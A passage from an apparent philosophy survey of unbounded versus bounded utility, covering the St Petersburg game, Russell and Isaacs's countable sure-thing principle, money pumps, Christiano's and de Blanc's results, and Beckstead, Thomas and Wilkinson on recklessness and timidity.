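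Toby Ord nevertheless gives the game an infinite value in *Evaluating the Infinite*. He goes through the payouts (2, 4, 8, …) in order of size and adds up each payout times its probability. Each payout adds 1, so the total for all payouts up to n is log₂ n, rounded down. Ord then replaces n with an infinite hyperreal number, ω, and values the game at log₂ ω, rounded down. A half chance of playing is worth half as much. The value depends on a convention, since adding up the same payouts toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ω and far larger. But Ord thinks that precise infinite values remove a common reason for bounding utility. He also objects that a bound changes our values even in finite cases, because an extra happy life can no longer be worth the same however many others there are.

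But his method doesn't give Lin a fair price. He also uses it to value endless lives. Take a life that contains one unit of utility in years 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing in the other years. The total up to year n is again log₂ n, rounded down, so his method gives this life the same value as the game. But the life contains infinite utility and the game always yields a finite amount, so the life is better however the coin lands. Treating them as equally good therefore violates dominance.

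Russell and Isaacs admit that having no fair price for a ticket isn't obviously irrational. Lin can still rank the ticket against anything else she might have.

### Paying for a wasted trip

Lin wins the ticket, which we can call A. She then sees that somebody in another town wants to swap a ticket for a separate St Petersburg game, B, for a ticket like hers, and will add 100 dollars. The trip costs 50 dollars, so going there and trading would leave her with B plus 50 dollars. She prefers that to A, and sets off. (If she didn't prefer it, she would have to prefer A plus 50 dollars to B, and the same story would work with the tickets reversed.)

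Before trading, she learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so B pays 16 dollars. Trading would now mean giving up A for 116 dollars, and she values A more than any finite sum. She refuses and goes home with A, 50 dollars poorer than if she had never left. She would have refused whichever toss first landed heads, because B pays a finite sum in every case.

A more careful agent would foresee the refusal and stay at home. Russell and Isaacs have a second case for that agent. The owner of B will visit Lin unless she pays 50 dollars to prevent it. During the visit, the owner will tell her what A pays and then offer her B in exchange for A and 100 dollars. Lin knows she will accept no matter what A pays, so for her the visit amounts to B minus 100 dollars. That is worse than A minus 50 dollars, so she pays to prevent the visit. But she could have allowed the visit and refused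 to trade, which would have left her with A and all her money.

Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any division of the states into finitely or infinitely many events, each with positive probability. If an agent finds B at least as good as A given each event, the agent must find B at least as good as A overall. If the agent also prefers B to A given at least one event, the agent must prefer B overall. With only finitely many events, the principle is essentially Savage's sure-thing principle.

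We can divide the states by the toss on which A's coin first lands heads. In each case, A pays a known finite sum and B is still an unplayed St Petersburg game, so Lin prefers B. By the principle, she must then prefer B overall. But if we divide the states by B's coin instead, the same reasoning requires her to prefer A overall, and she can't prefer each ticket to the other. (P7 would only make her indifferent between the tickets.) Goodsell accepts unbounded utility and therefore keeps only the finite principle.

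The argument assumes that Lin can compare any two gambles. Russell, in *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023), uses Negative Reflection, a principle that doesn't require this. Under this principle, if X isn't better than Y whatever the answer to some question is, then X isn't better than Y overall. Here the question is how much A pays. Whatever the sum, it isn't better than B minus 100 dollars, so A isn't better than B minus 100 dollars. But A offers the same payouts as B with the same probabilities, so by stochastic dominance A is better than B minus 100 dollars.

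Lin's attitude to information is also strange. Under ideal conditions, an agent who maximises a bounded expected utility never does worse, on average, by getting free information before choosing. But before her trip, Lin would rather commit to trading than wait to learn B's outcome. Russell and Isaacs add a test from Frank Arntzenius. If a friend with the same values and initial beliefs learns more than you do, and is allowed only to advise you, surely you should take the advice. A friend who knew B's outcome would tell Lin to keep A, whatever that outcome was, yet she thinks that trading is the better plan.

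### Resolute choice and single moments

Lin could avoid the loss by deciding at home to trade and then sticking to the plan whatever she learns. Philosophers call this resolute choice. But on the doorstep, she would have to hand over A for 116 dollars although she would much rather keep it. Russell and Isaacs see this as giving up, because Lin's preferences would guide her choice of a plan but none of her later choices. Gustafsson (2022) also argues against resolute choice in *Money-Pump Arguments*. His book defends each axiom of expected-utility theory with cases in which an agent who violates it pays to end up back where they started.

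Lin would have an easier time if she could bind herself in advance, perhaps with a contract that forces her to trade. She would then have no choice to make later, so she wouldn't need to act against her preferences. The contract would protect her money, but it would do little to resolve the problem with her preferences, because she would know when she signed it that she would regret it whatever B paid.

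Other philosophers, including Sarah Moss and Brian Hedden, hold that rationality applies only to an agent at a single moment. On this view, Lin at home and Lin on the doorstep are like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who each choose rationally but do badly together.

These replies would also excuse people who violate the finite sure-thing principle. Consider someone with the preferences that Allais described. An urn holds 100 balls, of which 11 are red. Ticket C pays 500,000 dollars if this person draws any red ball, and ticket D pays 2.5 million if they draw one of ten particular red balls. They own C but prefer D, so they pay 50 dollars to travel to a place where they can swap. When they arrive, they learn whether the ball is red. If it is, C pays 500,000 dollars for certain, which they prefer to a 10-in-11 chance of 2.5 million. If it isn't, both tickets are worthless. Either way they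 keep C and are 50 dollars poorer. (If they would rather have D once they know the ball is red, we can build a similar trap from the other half of Allais's example.)

If Lin's losses show nothing about her preferences, neither do this person's, and one of the main arguments for the finite principle fails. This doesn't prove the countable principle. Someone who has never found arguments of this kind convincing has no new reason to accept it, and Russell and Isaacs say they are not addressing such people.

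A defender of unbounded utility could instead restrict the principle so that it doesn't cover gambles that are better than every one of their possible outcomes. Apart from saving the theory, one reason to do this is that the unrestricted principle, like Countable Independence, would make a St Petersburg ticket better than itself. The restriction doesn't affect gambles with finitely many outcomes, since no such gamble can be better than all of its outcomes. But Lin still loses her 50 dollars, so the defender has to explain why that loss matters less than the one in Allais's case.

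### McGee's infinite series of bets

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, do think that infinity makes a difference. They discuss a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Vann McGee published this one in 1999. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers the following bets in advance:

| Bet | Possible loss | Possible gain | Expected gain |
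|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails comes on toss 1 | $9 if tails comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails comes on toss 2 | $21 if tails comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails comes on toss 3 | $45 if tails comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

The series continues with each loss twice the previous one plus two dollars and each gain twice the previous one plus three. Each bet has a positive expected gain, and these gains add up to 2 dollars. An agent who takes only the first N bets has an expected gain of 2 − 1/2^N dollars, which rises with each extra bet. But an agent who takes every bet always loses a dollar. For example, if tails first comes on toss 3, the agent wins 21 dollars on the third bet and loses 22 on the fourth. The agent can be led into this loss only if the stakes grow without limit. With bounded utility,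 some later bet would stop being attractive.

Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with a puzzle that involves neither chance nor unbounded utility. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. For each piece, she does better to take it, whatever other pieces she takes, but taking them all is a disaster. Eve should take a large finite number of pieces, even though she could always have taken one more. The same advice applies to the bets. Judging each bet favourable doesn't commit anyone to judging the whole infinite package favourable, so Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch books prove nothing in infinite cases.

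Arntzenius and colleagues also spread the losses over infinitely many people. The fourth bet, for example, can be split among 22 people who each risk $1 to win about $2.05. Each person then has a favourable bet, but the group still loses a dollar. They take this to show that the puzzle has little to do with unbounded utility, because each person's utility can be bounded. That's true if people value such small sums linearly, but the expected gains are so small that even slight risk aversion would make most of the bets unattractive.

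This seems a good answer to McGee, but it doesn't help Lin. Russell and Isaacs agree that we can't blame an agent for choosing an option that could be improved if every option could be. But Lin has only a few strategies to choose from, and one of them, staying at home, is better than what she does and can't be improved, since no other strategy is better in every state.

Arntzenius and colleagues have a different argument that does apply to her. They describe two lottery tickets with linked values, chosen so that whatever one ticket is worth, the other is worth on average at least 8/7 as much. If the first is worth 4 dollars, for instance, the second is worth 8 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 4/7, an average of about 4.57. Two friends who share their winnings sit in separate rooms, and each learns the value of one ticket. Each can pay a cent to add to their joint account the value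 of the unseen ticket minus the value of the known one. Both want to pay, but if both do, the two differences cancel and they lose two cents. A single person can lose two cents in the same way by making both choices in turn, with their memory of the first ticket's value erased in between.

According to Arntzenius and colleagues, people in this position are not irrational but suffer for "their inability to self bind". Russell and Isaacs reply that this is again the view that rationality applies only to single moments. That view is not specific to infinite cases, so it also implies that the person with the urn is not irrational.

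### Contradictions without a utility function

In 2022 the computer scientist Paul Christiano proved several results that don't involve choices over time. They don't assume that the agent has a utility function either, only preferences among all lotteries over some set of outcomes. In the simplest of them, these preferences have three properties:

- **Antisymmetry.** The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
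- **Unbounded utilities.** There are outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, … such that the agent prefers an even chance of x₀ or x₁ to x₀ for sure, an even chance of x₀ or x₂ to x₁, an even chance of x₀ or x₃ to x₂, and so on.
- **Dominance.** If the agent prefers B₁ to A₁, B₂ to A₂ and so on, then the agent prefers a mixture of all the Bs to the mixture of the As with the same weights.

Outcomes with utilities of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on would have the second property. Now consider the lottery

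L = ½x₀ + ¼x₁ + ⅛x₂ + (1/16)x₃ + …

and replace each outcome with the coin toss that the agent prefers to it:

½(½x₀ + ½x₁) + ¼(½x₀ + ½x₂) + ⅛(½x₀ + ½x₃) + …

By dominance, the agent prefers the new lottery to L. But the new lottery gives x₀ a probability of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, x₁ a probability of ¼, x₂ a probability of ⅛, and so on, which makes it identical to L. So the agent prefers L to itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

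This dominance condition is the strict part of Countable Independence, so the result is close to Russell and Isaacs's. The main difference is that Christiano doesn't assume that the preferences are complete, or even transitive.

Christiano's next result shows that we can't avoid the problem by treating all infinitely good lotteries as equally good, as the agent in Savage's example with a floor does. He weakens dominance so that it concerns only "at least as good as", assumes transitivity, and adds that if B is better than A, then any mixture of the two is better than A and worse than B. A St Petersburg ticket shows why these assumptions conflict. A half chance of a ticket is better than any finite sum. So whatever a ticket pays, a half chance of a new one is at least as good, and by weakened dominance a half chance is at least as good as a ticket. But a ticket is better than nothing, so a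 half chance of one, which is a mixture of the two, should be worse than a ticket.

If there are also arbitrarily bad outcomes, an even weaker form of dominance is enough to produce a contradiction. It says that a mixture of lotteries is better than a given outcome x if every lottery in it is better than x, and worse if every lottery in it is worse. Suppose a gamble pays 1 with probability ½, −3 with probability ¼, 9 with probability ⅛, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on, in units of utility. If we pair the payoffs starting with the first, the average payoffs within the pairs are −1/3, −3, −27 and so on. Every pair is worse than getting nothing, so the gamble is too. If we instead leave the first payoff by itself and start pairing from the second, the averages are 1, 1, 9, 81 and so on. Every part is then better than nothing, so the gamble is too.

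This argument works like rearranging the terms of the Pasadena game, but it leads to a contradiction in the agent's preferences, not just an undefined expectation. The agent in Savage's example avoids the contradiction because that agent's utility is bounded below.

Christiano also gives a version for people who doubt dominance altogether. He changes the payoffs to 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities, so that each pair of neighbouring payoffs averages zero, wherever we start pairing. He assumes that an agent who is indifferent between nothing and every part of a mixture is also indifferent between nothing and the whole mixture. If we pair from the first payoff, the gamble is as good as nothing. If we pair from the second, everything after the first payoff is as good as nothing, so the gamble is a half chance of 1 and a half chance of something worth nothing, which should be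 better than nothing.

Christiano thinks bounding utility is by far the easiest solution, though he notes that we may not be free to choose how we feel about extreme outcomes. For someone who can't accept a bound, he suggests giving up preferences among arbitrary probability distributions.

### Beliefs that keep expectations finite

Each of these contradictions requires a gamble whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. An agent with unbounded utility will never face such a gamble if they assign small enough probabilities to extreme outcomes. Fishburn's restricted lotteries and Jeffrey's theory both depend on a condition of this kind.

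The reply is mathematically correct, but it's much less clear that anyone's beliefs satisfy the condition. Christiano says that he became dissatisfied with unbounded utility before he had any theorems. He had tried to calculate things like the value of faster technological progress, with utility proportional to population size, and could find no sensible way to do it.

One suggestion is to consider only finitely many outcomes at a time. Christiano objects that a person may face any of infinitely many decisions during their life. Even if each decision has finitely many outcomes, the person's parents have to decide how to raise them, and that decision has infinitely many possible outcomes.

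de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, identifies a large class of beliefs for which the reply fails. He represents the environment as a function that takes a whole number, the agent's action, and returns another, the result. The agent has tried finitely many actions and knows their results. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the known results, and each has a positive probability.
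- The probabilities don't shrink too fast. Some computable function gives a positive lower limit for the probability of each hypothesis, depending on its place in a standard list of programs.
- Utility depends on the result, and its size, ignoring the sign, is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

It follows that no untried action has a finite expected utility. For any such action, let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs returns for it. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each B(n), some hypothesis fits all the known results and predicts that the action will lead to a result whose utility, positive or negative, is at least B(n) in size. The probability of this hypothesis is above the computable lower bound, so infinitely often it is not small enough to offset the utility. Infinitely many terms in the expectation are then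 at least 1 in size, so the series can't converge.

De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has finite expectations under such beliefs exactly when it is bounded. If utility is unbounded above but has a lower bound, every untried action has infinite expected utility, so an agent who compares only expectations is indifferent among them. Beliefs of this general type come from theoretical models of AI such as AIXI, which considers all computable environments. Human beliefs may differ, and de Blanc's theorem doesn't cover an agent who rules out some computable environments entirely.

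An agent could also satisfy the condition by lowering the probability of each hypothesis according to how much utility is at stake in it. This violates de Blanc's second assumption. But then, as in Jeffrey's theory, the agent's beliefs about the world are tied to what they care about.

### Infinitely better outcomes

Countable Independence excludes Lin's preferences, but it allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. Russell and Isaacs illustrate this with Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She prefers whichever gamble gives her the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only if those chances are equal.

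The condition that Maggie satisfies and Lin doesn't is called Limitedness. Y is at least twice as good as X, relative to a baseline Z, if an even chance of Y or Z is at least as good as X. Limitedness says that no infinite sequence of gambles can keep getting at least twice as good relative to the same baseline. Lin violates it with the sequence $2, $4, $8 and so on, relative to a baseline of $0. Maggie can't violate it, because each step would have to double a probability or move from no chance of the aquarium to some chance, and no probability can keep doubling forever.

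Russell represents preferences that satisfy Countable Independence with sequences of bounded numbers, compared in alphabetical order. To rank two gambles, we compare the averages of their first numbers, then of their second numbers, and so on, stopping at the first place where the averages differ. Some preferences need sequences longer than an ordinary infinite list, with further places after all the finitely numbered ones. But every set of places must include an earliest one, and earlier places matter infinitely more than later ones, so there is always a most important level of value. Over an endless series of days, an agent can therefore care infinitely more about each day's happiness than about the next day's, but cannot care infinitely more about each day's happiness than about the previous day's.

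Russell and Isaacs find this structure surprising. They show that Countable Independence holds exactly when outcomes can be added so that every gamble has a fair price, without violating dominance or the usual independence axiom. Lin's lack of a fair price and her wasted trip therefore have the same source.

Deriving bounded real utilities from Countable Independence also requires the Archimedean condition, and Russell and Isaacs think the main reason for assuming it is mathematical convenience. Without it, Countable Independence protects agents from the St Petersburg game but not from Pascal's wager, in which a single outcome is infinitely good. Dropping the condition doesn't help someone who values every happy year equally. Such a person doesn't regard any finite lifespan as infinitely better than another, and their preferences violate Limitedness just as Lin's do.

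Russell and Isaacs end up unsure whether to accept their own principle, because some of the preferences it forbids seem reasonable. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any nonzero chance of extra years of life, if the number of years were large enough. This preference seems coherent. But Methuselah would also exchange any finite lifespan for a gamble certain to give him a finite lifespan, and he would make Lin's mistakes with years instead of dollars. Russell and Isaacs are more troubled by versions in which the prize is saving many people from harm, because rationality would then seem to conflict with morality as well as prudence.

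## Tiny chances of enormous prizes, with and without a bound

Unbounded utility also matters for simple gambles, where the contradictions about infinite lotteries don't arise. Suppose an agent with linear utility can have 10^6 units of some good for certain, or take a 1 in 10^12 chance of 10^20 units and otherwise get nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of

10^−12 × 10^20 = 10^8,

which is a hundred times the utility of the sure million. The agent therefore gambles, and in all but one case in a trillion ends up with nothing.

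The same result holds for other numbers. If the sure good has utility v and the chance of the prize is p, the gamble is better whenever the prize has a utility above v/p. If utility has no upper bound, such a prize always exists. Diminishing returns only make the required prize larger. With Cramer's square root, the prize must exceed 10^30 units. With logarithmic utility, if losing leaves a single unit, it must exceed a 1 followed by six trillion zeros. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this willingness to gamble recklessness. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, calls it fanaticism and argues for it.

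### Aumann's long and happy life

In 1977 Robert Aumann argued that it would be very unreasonable to accept almost certain death for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises the argument. It compares a long and happy life for certain with a gamble that gives some prize with probability λ and immediate death otherwise. If utility is unbounded, then for every λ above zero some prize makes the gamble better. Someone with a long and happy life ahead of them should therefore accept a 99.9999% chance of dying at once, provided the prize for surviving is good enough.

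An agent's utility has an upper bound if, at even one probability of winning, the agent would refuse to risk death for a prize, however good the prize. Let death have a utility of 0 and the long and happy life a utility of 1. If the agent would never give up that life for a one-in-a-million chance of a prize and death otherwise, no outcome has a utility above a million. An agent with bounded utility must still accept some tiny risk of death for a penny, but only unbounded utility requires accepting almost certain death for a tiny chance of something wonderful.

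Perhaps we recoil only because we can't imagine a life a million times better than a long and happy one. But if there is no such life, Aumann is right about the upper bound. His argument is weaker for prizes spread over many people. Even if there is a limit to how good one life can be, saving a million lives could still be worth at least a million times as much as saving one. Wilkinson therefore uses examples with many separate lives.

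Lehmann points out that Aumann's argument doesn't count against infinite utility. Suppose a patient with a few weeks to live can have an operation that will either give them a long and happy life or kill them on the table. A patient who wants the operation no matter how small its chance of success treats the long and happy life as infinitely better than the remaining weeks. Presumably nothing is infinitely better than a long and happy life, so if any outcome has infinite utility, that one does. It may even be the best possible outcome, in which case no prize would be worth risking it for and Aumann's gamble cannot arise.

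The reply works only if there is also a limit on how many times better than a long and happy life an outcome can be. If some outcomes were twice as good, four times as good and so on without end, a tiny chance of one of them would again be worth almost certain death. Lehmann's patient violates continuity, because they would give up their last weeks for an operation with a 1 in 10^100 chance of success. Aumann's argument therefore doesn't rule out infinite utility, but allowing infinite utility doesn't stop people from risking a great deal for a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

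### Caution near the ceiling

Now let u(N) = N/(N + 1000), which rises with N but never reaches 1. The sure 10^6 units have a utility of about 0.999, and the 1 in 10^12 chance of 10^20 units has an expected utility of about 10^−12. The agent would prefer even a sure millionth of a unit to that gamble.

But this agent also turns down gambles that look excellent. If a gamble has a 1% risk of getting nothing, its expected utility is below 0.99 however large the prize, so the agent keeps the sure million. In general, if the agent can have N units for certain, it refuses any gamble with a chance of 1000/(N + 1000) or more of getting nothing, because every prize has a utility below 1.

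| Sure amount | Utility | Risk of getting nothing that no prize can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.990 | 0.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.0001% |

This may be sensible for someone deciding about their own money. It is much less attractive if the units are lives saved, since the agent would rather save a million people for certain than have a 99% chance of saving eight billion. If the units are years of life shared equally among a million people, the agent would give each of them one more year for certain rather than a 99% chance of a hundred more, although almost all of them would probably want the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas note that principles connecting what is better overall with what is better for each person can be used to argue for unbounded utility.

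The caution extends to larger risks too. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, an agent chooses between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the upper bound, the agent chooses the first bet to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

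### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that avoiding both recklessness and extreme caution requires giving up transitivity. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the number of years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but it has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and they die that night.

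An agent whose utility is linear in years makes every exchange, because each one multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. An agent with u(N) = N/(N + 1000) makes the first six and stops with a 99.4% chance of a million years. The seventh would multiply the years by ten again, but the gain in utility would be too small to make up for the 0.1% reduction in probability.

Beckstead and Thomas call the second kind of agent timid. However strictly we define "slight", a timid agent will sometimes find that no increase in the prize makes up for a slight reduction in its probability. If an agent isn't timid, we can start with any sure good, reduce its probability slightly, increase the prize until the agent prefers the result, and then repeat. If every step cuts the probability by 0.1%, the probability falls below 1 in 10^12 after 27,618 steps. By transitivity, the agent prefers the last gamble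 to the original sure good. We can bring the probability as close to zero as we like in finitely many steps, so the agent is reckless.

(Could the slight reductions approach some threshold without ever crossing it? The definition rules this out, because probabilities on either side of a threshold can also be close together.)

The proof does not assume expected-utility theory. An agent who maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when their utility function has no upper bound, and timid exactly when it has one.

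The remaining possibility is to prefer each ticket to the one before it, but prefer the first ticket to the last. Beckstead and Thomas don't examine this in detail, though they think their argument gives some support to people who already doubt transitivity. The familiar objection is that the agent would pay to swap the last ticket for the first, accept all the devil's offers again, and then pay to swap again.

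#### Which step to refuse

A timid agent has to stop somewhere, and Beckstead and Thomas give a second series of steps that makes stopping look worse. A rescue scheme has a 10% chance of being activated, and then saves 1,000 people. We can redesign it to save 10,000 people, but in 1% of the cases in which it is activated, it malfunctions and saves only 999. This seems clearly better. The next design saves 100,000 people, or 998 if it malfunctions, and so on. After a thousand changes, the scheme saves 10^1003 people with probability 9.9% and otherwise nobody.

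An agent with u(N) = N/(N + 1000) accepts the first six changes and rejects the seventh. The seventh change would save ten billion people instead of one billion if the scheme works, but one person fewer if it malfunctions. The agent rejects it even though the malfunction has only a 0.1% chance of happening and the scheme is 99 times as likely to work.

#### Recklessness without expected utility

Reckless theories also have problems that don't depend on expected utility. If an agent is reckless, then for any good outcome x₀ there is an x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀, an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁, and so on. Suppose a gamble gives each x_n, from x₁ onwards, with probability 2^−n. For each n, the gamble is at least as good as a 2^−n chance of x_n alone, which is better than x_(n−1). The gamble is therefore better than everything it can yield, which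 was the source of the trouble with the two St Petersburg tickets.

A reckless agent who thinks an infinite prize is better than any finite one will prefer any chance of an infinite prize to every sure finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could either build an excellent but finite utopia or spend its resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. The search never succeeds, but as long as the civilisation sees any chance of success, it keeps searching and never builds the utopia.

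### Happy lives elsewhere

If utility is a bounded function of total welfare, local decisions can depend on people whom no one involved can affect. Let N now be the number of happy lives in the whole history of the universe, and keep u(N) = N/(N + 1000). Suppose an agent can either create 1,000 happy lives for certain or take a 50% chance of creating 3,000.

If there are no other happy lives, the sure option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble 0.375. But if 10,000 people live happily in a distant galaxy, the figures are 0.9167 and 0.9188, and the agent should gamble. The ranking changes when the number of distant lives passes 2,000. Wilkinson calls this kind of complaint the Egyptology objection. It comes from population ethics, where critics used it against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child might depend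 on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

The bound doesn't even reliably prevent reckless choices. With this utility function, a known background of slightly more than 10^18 happy lives is enough to make the agent prefer a 1 in 10^12 chance of 10^20 more lives to 10^6 more for certain. All the possible totals are so close to the bound that their utilities barely differ, but the gamble now has the higher expected utility.

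Uncertainty about the background leads to stranger results. Beckstead and Thomas describe cases like the one below, in which a distant galaxy may contain a million happy lives. The columns show three possibilities with their probabilities, and the entries are total numbers of happy lives.

| Option | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10^6 | 0 | 0 |
| Small project | 10^6 | 10^6 | 0 |
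| Large project | 10^6 + 10^18 | 0 | 0 |

The large project creates a trillion times as many lives as the small one and is 500 times as likely to succeed. But it adds less than 0.0005 to expected utility, because it succeeds only when the distant galaxy is already full of happy people. The small project adds about 0.001, so the agent chooses it.

For similar reasons, an agent with bounded utility may also pursue long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was horrible. Suppose total welfare is almost certainly 10^9 units, but there is a one in a million chance that the theory is true and the total is zero. Giving people a further million units if the theory is false adds about 10^−9 to expected utility. Giving them ten units only if it is true adds about 10^−8, so the agent should act on the theory.

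#### Separate ceilings

Russell describes a bounded theory that avoids these problems. It applies one bounded function to the near part of the universe and another to the distant part and adds the results, instead of applying a single bounded function to the total. The distant part then contributes the same amount to every option, so it can't affect the choice.

The drawback of giving each galaxy its own bound is that losses in one may be impossible to make up for in another. Once a distant galaxy is close to its upper bound, no number of additional happy lives there can compensate for a large loss here. The total value also depends on where people live. If each of two galaxies has the utility function N/(N + 1000), where N is the number of happy lives in it, a million happy lives in one galaxy have a utility of 0.999, but half a million in each have a total of 1.996. It is hard to see why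 moving half the population should nearly double the value of the world.

Russell also shows that the objection from distant lives applies beyond bounded utility. Let W be a St Petersburg lottery whose prizes are happy lives. With an additional coin, as in the example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, we can construct a lottery X here and a lottery Y in a distant galaxy that are each slightly worse than W but together always create as many lives as two copies of W. If distant lotteries never affected local rankings, replacing one W with X would make things worse, and replacing the other with Y would make them worse again, yet the total number of lives would be the same. So anyone who respects stochastic dominance and cares only about the total must sometimes take distant lotteries into account.

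This reply weakens the objection, but most of its force remains. With linear utility, distant lives never affect a choice between simple gambles if the expected number of distant lives is finite. If utility is a bounded function of the total, they can affect even a choice between a thousand lives for certain and an even chance of three thousand. Someone could require only that choices between simple gambles be independent of distant lives, and Russell confirms that this restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance. But he asks what could justify it without also justifying the general principle, which is false if only totals matter.

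### Wilkinson's defence of recklessness

Wilkinson accepts recklessness for moral decisions. In his main example, a donor can spend 2,000 dollars on bednets and save one person from malaria, or fund speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. This second donation has a tiny chance of making it possible to create infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice even if that chance is 1 in 10^100, and he reaches the same conclusion for a large enough finite number of lives.

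Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If we treat 1% as zero, our reaction to a probability of 1 in 10^100 is weak evidence.

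The psychological evidence does count against the intuition, but it also weakens the case against timidity. The devil's exchanges may look attractive partly because we treat 99.9% as certainty, and our intuitions about numbers like 10^50,000 are hardly more reliable. So we have a reason to rely less on our reactions to particular gambles and more on general principles, as Wilkinson goes on to do.

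Wilkinson also considers Bradley Monton's objection that we shouldn't maximise expected value because we only live once. The usual defence of maximising is that gains and losses average out in the long run, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one in a trillion chance to come up. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral decisions, so recklessness could still be a good policy for all of them together. This helps if there are enough people. If a trillion people each take an independent one in a trillion chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. For chances of 1 in 10^100, the answer requires vastly more decision-makers, and Wilkinson thinks our universe plausibly contains infinitely many.

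#### Changing the scale

One of Wilkinson's principles is that multiplying all the values in two gambles by the same positive number should never reverse their ranking. The function N/(N + 1000) violates this. It ranks an even chance of three happy lives above one happy life for certain (0.0015 against 0.0010), but it ranks 1,000 happy lives for certain above an even chance of 3,000.

If an agent keeps the principle but refuses to be reckless, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even the smallest benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson thinks either result is worse than recklessness.

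A defender of bounded utility has to reject the principle, and it isn't clear that this is a bad result. Wilkinson argues that total welfare has no natural unit, so nothing in the values themselves distinguishes a choice from a scaled-up copy of it. But a thousand lives are different from one life whatever unit we use, and an agent may care about risk differently when more lives are at stake. Insisting that attitudes to risk never vary with the stakes is close to assuming that utility is unbounded.

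#### Learning about the past

Wilkinson's last argument concerns agents who aren't reckless but whose rankings never depend on a known background. Using a theorem by Christian Tarsney, he shows that uncertainty about the background can still affect their choices. Suppose we know very little about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. Then there are a safe option and a risky one with two properties:

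- Whatever archaeologists might discover about the valley, the risky option would not be better than the safe one.
- Given our present uncertainty, the risky option is better by stochastic dominance.

The agent therefore knows that further research would reverse their present judgement whatever it found. Wilkinson considers this far more absurd than recklessness.

Russell finds a serious flaw in the argument. The argument relies on Negative Reflection, which recklessness itself violates if stochastic dominance holds, as the case of the two tickets illustrated. So a reckless agent can't object when other people violate Negative Reflection. If we accept Negative Reflection, we have an argument against recklessness.

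Russell then looks for a weaker principle that a reckless agent can accept, and finds one in the ordinary sure-thing principle for finitely many cases. The utility function −2^−n, where n is the number of happy lives, illustrates the resulting argument. As long as n isn't negative, utility stays between −1 and 0, so the agent isn't reckless. If we add k happy lives to every outcome, all expected utilities are multiplied by 2^−k and their order stays the same. So a known background, such as the number of happy Egyptians, never affects how the agent ranks the options.

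Bad outcomes cause the difficulty. If n can be negative because unhappy lives outweigh happy ones, utility has no lower bound. It falls to −1,024 at n = −10 and to about minus one million at n = −20. The agent will therefore accept a large certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a big enough one. Russell proves more generally that an agent is reckless about gains or about losses if it satisfies the finite sure-thing principle and stochastic dominance, ignores known backgrounds, can make up for losses in one place with gains in another, and can compare the simplest gambles with the status quo.

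This is a good argument for anyone who trusts these principles only in finite cases. But Russell notes that similar considerations about regret and the value of information support both the finite and the infinite versions of the sure-thing principle, and the infinite version rules out recklessness. He thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the available views. Still, his result shows that an agent whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor, and who keeps the other principles, must either let known backgrounds affect their choices or accept that some losses cannot be made up for elsewhere.

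### Where to put the ceiling

The number 1,000 in N/(N + 1000) was arbitrary, and changing it can reverse the agent's decisions. If we replace it with K, the agent prefers the 1 in 10^12 chance of 10^20 units to a sure 10^6 when K is above roughly 1.01 × 10^18, and takes the sure 10^6 when K is lower. It seems odd that a person's duty in such a case could depend on whether K is 10^17 or 10^19.

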